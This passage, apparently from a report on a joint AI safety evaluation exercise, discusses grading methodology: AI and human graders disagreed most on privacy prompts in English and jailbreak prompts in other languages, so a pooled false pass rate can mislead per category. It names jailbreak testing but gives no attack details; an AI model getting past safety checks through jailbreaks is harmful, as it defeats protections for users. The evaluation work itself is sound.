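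An evaluator who reports results for a single type of harm needs enough human grades for that type. In the joint exercise, the AI grader and human graders disagreed most about privacy in English and about jailbreaks in the other languages where participants tested them. A false pass rate averaged over all prompts could therefore be badly wrong for either category.
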